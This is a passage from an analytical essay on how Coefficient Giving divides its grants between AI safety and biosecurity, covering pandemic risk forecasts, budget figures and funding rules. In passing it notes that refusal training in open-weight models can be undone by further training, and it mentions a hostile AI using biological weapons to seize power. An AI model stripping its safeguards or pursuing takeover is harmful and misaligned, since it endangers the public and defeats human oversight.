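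Berger's remark of March 2025 has therefore held up, at least as a description of where the companies' own assessments were heading. His organisation's later prediction about synthetic biology also has some support. Moulange described an experiment in which scientists used an AI model to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Many of the designs worked in the laboratory, and some outperformed natural viruses of the same family. These viruses cannot infect people, and skilled scientists built them, so the experiment is evidence about what experts may become able to do. The claim that defences are readily available is more optimistic, and it fits respirators better than protected buildings.

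There is still little public evidence on skilled users. To improve it, the biosecurity team's 2026 call included a request for "rule-in" evaluations, tests whose positive result would be convincing enough to make people act. One suggestion was a study like the recent ones of beginners, testing whether AI can help experts with dangerous new pathogens. The team also wanted to know how fast freely downloadable models were catching up. A company cannot withdraw a model once it has released it in that form, and Moulange said that users can undo the model's refusal training with simple further training. Even if the strongest models are well guarded, their abilities may later become available without safeguards.

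### How likely an AI-enabled pandemic is

Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1 to 2 per cent and expected it to rise significantly in later years. Even if the annual chance stayed the same, the chance of at least one such pandemic over a decade would be between 10 and 18 per cent. He said his estimate for 2026 was consistent with a survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute. Open Philanthropy had awarded the institute a prize for work that challenged Open Philanthropy's views on AI risk.

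That is a high figure for something that has never happened. The Center for Global Development estimates an even chance of another pandemic as bad as COVID within 25 years, or about 2.7 per cent a year from all causes. If the two forecasts refer to events of similar size, the risk of an AI-enabled pandemic would already be between a third and three quarters of the total risk of a COVID-scale pandemic.

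Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI models would improve and overestimated how much a beginner could do with them. In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger pointed out that new models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most forecasters and subject experts had predicted. But the panel for the laboratory trial expected AI to more than double beginners' success, and it did not. A forecast of an AI-enabled pandemic depends on both judgements, so the 1 to 2 per cent estimate could be far too high or far too low.

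## How was money divided between AI and biosecurity, and on what grounds?

Berger's organisation, Coefficient Giving, committed between five and six dollars to AI safety for every dollar to biosecurity in 2024 and 2025, according to its September 2026 post about scaling up both. The post's author says they have led grantmaking in both areas for 18 months, which fits Emily Oehlsen, who took on AI in March 2025.

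| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion (forecast for the year) |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million (by September) |
| Ratio | 5.6 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | not comparable |

The ratio barely changed in 2025 because both budgets roughly doubled. The 2026 figures give a ratio of 6.7 to 1, but the AI figure covers the whole year and the biosecurity figure stops in September. If biosecurity grants continued at the same pace, they would reach $200 million to $225 million by December, and the ratio would be between 4.4 and 5 to 1. Large grants make even that projection uncertain. In August 2026, the organisation committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving, about as much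 as biosecurity had received that year.

The true gap is probably wider. The AI figures cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. They probably leave out grants for AI governance and policy, which Berger described in his 2025 letter as the work of a separate team.

The 2026 figures are also hard to reconcile with the organisation's overall giving. Berger told Smith that it was on track to give away $2 billion that year. About half of that was for charities recommended by GiveWell, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Adding $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity takes the total past $2 billion, before counting any grants for farm animals or housing. Most likely, the AI figure includes commitments that the organisation will pay over several years. For example, its $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks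 AI progress, covers three years.

### The review of 2022 and 2023

Berger has explained the division of money between global health and wellbeing and global catastrophic risks in much more detail than the division between AI and biosecurity. At the end of 2022, staff began a review to advise Tuna and Moskovitz on how much should go to each of the two broader portfolios. AI and biosecurity both belonged to the global catastrophic risks portfolio, so the review could change their combined budget without settling how to share it.

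The organisation's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. In March 2024 they were still about a quarter below their level at the end of 2021. Berger argued that the loss should fall mainly on global health grants, because they cluster close to the funding bar, while grants against catastrophic risks range from far below it to far above it.

In an invented example, a funder chooses among four health grants that do 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 units of good per dollar, and four catastrophic-risk grants that do 0.2, 0.5, 4 and 10. If it requires at least 1 unit per dollar, it makes all four health grants and the best two catastrophic-risk grants. If it raises the minimum to 1.5, it drops all the health grants but keeps both catastrophic-risk grants.

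Open Philanthropy roughly doubled its bar for global health and wellbeing, so that a grant had to buy about a year of healthy life for every $50. It also reduced its planned giving to GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund strengthened the case for funding work to reduce catastrophic risks. Berger said that he and his colleagues had expected the fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to this work. Without it, they cut their forecast of future funding for the field by more than half, and good projects that FTX might have supported now needed money. Early in 2023, Open Philanthropy lifted a pause on new funding commitments in this area.

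It also raised its bar for that portfolio, because Berger wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some grants from the FTX years. One of its earlier grants, made when money seemed plentiful, helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event space near Oxford. That grant would not have met the new bar, but Berger did not think this alone made it a mistake. He argued that if a funder's expected funding halves and all its old grants still look good, it was probably spending too cautiously before. He did regret not objecting to the purchase, because it damaged other people's reputations.

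The review ended with an aim to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if staff could find enough grants above the higher bar. Berger thought this might be possible because the supply of such grants had been growing by about 50 per cent a year. In Oehlsen's figures, combined commitments to AI and biosecurity more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

Only one of Berger's reasons was specific to AI. Public interest had surged after ChatGPT, which made AI risk less neglected as a topic, but little other philanthropic money had followed. Governments had become more willing to act. Berger also now expected AI to change the world more than he had previously thought, but he did not reassess biosecurity in the same way.

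### What the logarithmic rule would imply

Berger's argument about FTX relies on the rule of thumb that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to a field's funding, so halving the funding doubles the good the next dollar does. This makes returns logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of funding adds the same amount of good. Expected funding for catastrophic risks had fallen by more than half, so Berger expected the next grant to do more than twice as much good as before.

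He did not use the rule to divide money between AI and biosecurity, but we can, as an illustration. A funder does the most good when the next dollar is worth the same in both fields, so it should fund them in proportion to their values of k. If Open Philanthropy had been the only funder of both, the 2025 split would have been right only if doubling the money for AI safety did 5.4 times as much good as doubling the money for biosecurity.

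This calculation could use estimates from Ajeya Cotra, who managed the organisation's technical AI safety grants until 2024. She put the existential risk from AI at about 20 to 30 per cent and from biology at about 1 to 3 per cent, relying partly on Snyder-Beattie for the second figure. At the midpoints, the risk from AI is 12.5 times as large. If doubling the money removed the same share of each risk, roughly $385 million of the $416 million committed in 2025 should have gone to AI and $31 million to biosecurity, less than half of what biosecurity received.

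On these numbers, the actual split makes sense only if doubling biosecurity funding would remove about 2.3 times as large a share of the risk as doubling AI safety funding would. Across the full span of Cotra's ranges, that multiple could be from 1.2 to 5.6.

The split also depends on how much others already spend. If governments already spent $300 million a year on defences suited to the worst pandemics, the same target of 5.4 to 1 would require more than $1.6 billion for AI safety before a funder gave biosecurity anything. If nobody else spent anything, the rule would always favour giving biosecurity something, because k/F grows without limit as F approaches zero. Snyder-Beattie's estimate that fewer than 100 people worked full time on strategies covering the worst cases suggests that the field is closer to having no other funding.

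### A shortage of people

Cotra was writing about careers when she gave those estimates. She bet that some generalists (people good at operations, analysis or writing) should leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. She thought AI was much more important overall, but that biosecurity was more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work, such as stockpiling protective equipment, that could remove a large part of the risk. She said biology was not her field.

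One reader asked whether Cotra's figure for biology included pandemics caused with the help of AI. She guessed that it covered accidents and people misusing AI, but not a hostile AI using biological weapons to seize power. Since the same defences might help against that too, she thought the comparison slightly understated the case for biosecurity. She answered the objection that work on AI could also bring large benefits by saying that most of the generalists she had in mind were working to prevent takeover or misuse, so comparing risks was fair. Her advice does not show that the budget should shift as well, because a field can have enough money but too few people, and new staff may allow it to spend more.

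Berger later changed his explanation for the low spending. In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the longtermist team was significantly underspending its budget because it did not know where to put the money, and he used this as an argument against longtermism. Three years later, by then in charge of that side of the organisation, he concluded that it had hired too slowly. Its grantmaking had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while its programme staff had only doubled, which left too few people to pursue the new opportunities.

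Readers raised the same problem when Open Philanthropy posted the 2024 letter on the Effective Altruism Forum. One estimated that the organisation was spending at most $150 million a year on AI risk, and called its plan to double spending on catastrophic risks potentially "wildly conservative" because many forecasters expected transformative AI within ten years. Open Philanthropy replied that it lacked staff and asked people to apply for jobs. The reader suggested that each employee could also give away more money. In 2026 Coefficient Giving did this by making larger grants and requiring fewer approvals, but Oehlsen still named staff time as the main limit.

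Berger's regrets about spending concerned AI specifically. The organisation had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and he called that pace too slow. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier grants. He also thought he and his colleagues had been slow to notice that better AI models were making the research more productive. Spending on this research more than tripled to $157 million in 2025, according to his 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving.

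When staff time is scarcer than money, the logarithmic rule is a poor guide to dividing funds between AI and biosecurity. A funder then has to compare how much good an hour of a grantmaker's work does in each area, and a programme's budget can grow because it has found good staff, regardless of the size of the risk. This may partly explain why AI and biosecurity grew at similar rates in 2025.

### Shorter timelines and larger ambitions

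Berger came late to the view that AI might soon transform the world. He recalled in the 2026 letter that he had at first doubted whether AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he half expected progress to slow. By March 2026 he regarded continued rapid progress as the default, and admitted that people who predicted the early arrival of artificial general intelligence had been more accurate than he had. He added in a footnote that such extrapolation from recent growth can also drive financial bubbles.

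He warned in the same letter that AI spending might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might choose to build new organisations that could absorb more money later. Six months later, AI spending was on course to nearly triple. Oehlsen attributed the urgency to faster AI progress and a possible wave of new donors. She reported the growth in biosecurity but gave no separate argument for it, although the biosecurity programme had already passed the $100 million that Coefficient Giving expected it to direct that year.

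In 2026 Berger shifted from comparing what the next dollar would achieve in each area towards solving whole problems, which also affects how budgets are set. He wrote that many of the organisation's best grants were far above its funding bar, but became possible only after someone on its staff recruited a founder or helped create the grantee.

A funder who looks only at existing proposals would miss such grants. Suppose a biosecurity officer could spend a year either approving ten grants that each barely meet the funding bar or setting up one organisation that later does five times as much good per dollar. The second choice looks worse until the new organisation can spend the money. Snyder-Beattie's work on respirators follows this pattern. He thought the first three parts of his defence plan might cost up to $1 billion. Biosecurity commitments from 2024 to September 2026 total about $245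 million, and most of the programme's budget goes to prevention, so paying for those parts would require much larger budgets or other buyers.

This approach makes the division between AI and biosecurity harder to judge from outside. Under the older method, Berger could in principle have defended the split by comparing the next grant in each field. If the budget depends on how much a capable leader thinks a problem needs, a field without such a leader may get too little, as Berger thought had happened with protecting AI systems from theft. He wanted to keep some of the older method because a funder who accepts any grant above the bar is more likely to listen to applicants.

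### Donors who choose the cause

Donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million of the money the organisation directed in 2025, roughly a fifth of the total. Many of them support particular causes, and Berger warned in 2025 that their dollars are "not fungible", meaning that the organisation cannot spend money given for one cause on another. The overall split is therefore weaker evidence than it once was of what he and his colleagues would choose.

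A gift restricted to one cause can still indirectly fund another. If a donor gives $10 million for biosecurity, and the organisation responds by moving $10 million of Good Ventures' money from biosecurity to AI, the gift has in effect paid for AI. Berger acknowledged that the organisation had no clear principles for handling this risk, beyond telling donors about it and any safeguards in their case.

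The logarithmic rule encourages such adjustments, since each dollar from another funder lowers the value of the next one. A forum user complained in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had cut a grant by exactly the amount another funder had promised the same project. The user later withdrew the suggestion that Open Philanthropy had broken a promise. One of its employees did not recognise the case but agreed that it was bad practice to fully offset other funders' contributions after approving a grant.

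The same question applies on a much larger scale to the new money expected from AI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that donors connected with OpenAI and Anthropic would hold about $370 billion for philanthropy and might give away a tenth of it each year. At a public debate in July 2026, published by Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger said the estimate was reasonable but very uncertain. He thought donors who already had money should spend it faster, because there might be fewer cheap and effective opportunities later.

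Berger expected historically large increases in funding for AI safety. If they come, the rule that favoured catastrophic risks after FTX collapsed would favour moving some of Coefficient Giving's own money from AI to biosecurity, unless the new donors fund biosecurity too. Berger has not drawn that conclusion, and FTX's collapse is a good reason to wait until the new money arrives.

Dependence on AI wealth also leaves funding exposed to a fall in AI shares. TNW argued that such a fall would shrink the money for scrutinising AI companies just when scrutiny was most needed. A commenter quoted in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) suggested that the loss might matter less because safety funding would be less valuable if AI stalled. That reply is weaker for biosecurity, because a natural pandemic or a mirror bacterium would be just as deadly after a market crash.

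Coefficient Giving has dealt with a narrower conflict of interest. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient Giving will normally give the foundation any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies, so that it does not profit from them. This does not protect either programme if the donors' own fortunes fall.

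### Objections to the allocation

Berger had expected to revisit the division of funding between health and catastrophic risks before the end of 2026, but it is unclear whether that review has taken place. The nearest public decision came in July, when Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell’s recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). The organisation called the increase a one-off surge, driven mainly by its expectations of future giving.

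The increase fits the 2022 reasoning, applied in reverse. When a funder becomes richer and lowers its bar, many health grants that had narrowly missed it should now pass. Coefficient Giving reported that Good Ventures' assets had risen by about 50 per cent since the end of 2023, and *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) noted that both organisations had lowered their thresholds.

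In *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, Dalva objected that the decision was bad for people with a wide range of beliefs about AI and biosecurity. Dalva became much less opposed after being told that the money did not compete much with those causes. The increases in all three budgets make that reply plausible for 2026, though the money could also have stayed invested for later grants. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that Coefficient Giving now displays only selected grants, which makes the reply hard for outsiders to check.

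Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who once sat on GiveWell's board, questions whether private donors should make such choices without public scrutiny. He told Berger in the Asterisk debate that large-scale philanthropy uses private wealth, with help from tax subsidies, to influence public life. He thinks donors can justify this power by paying for long experiments and then asking a democratic public to adopt those that work. Asterisk receives money from Coefficient Giving.

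Berger sees large gifts as the same kind of thing as ordinary people's donations, and thinks Reich leaves too little room for individuals to act on their own idea of the good. He also argued that philanthropy can serve people whom markets and elections neglect, such as poor people abroad who cannot vote in the United States. That argument fits malaria vaccines better than biosecurity, since American voters would be among the victims of an engineered pandemic. For biosecurity, Berger can rely on his broader point that governments underprovide many public goods. Reich's test also suits biosecurity fairly well, because a philanthropist can pay to develop and test a cheap respirator, but a government would probably have to buy a stockpile for 30 million workers.
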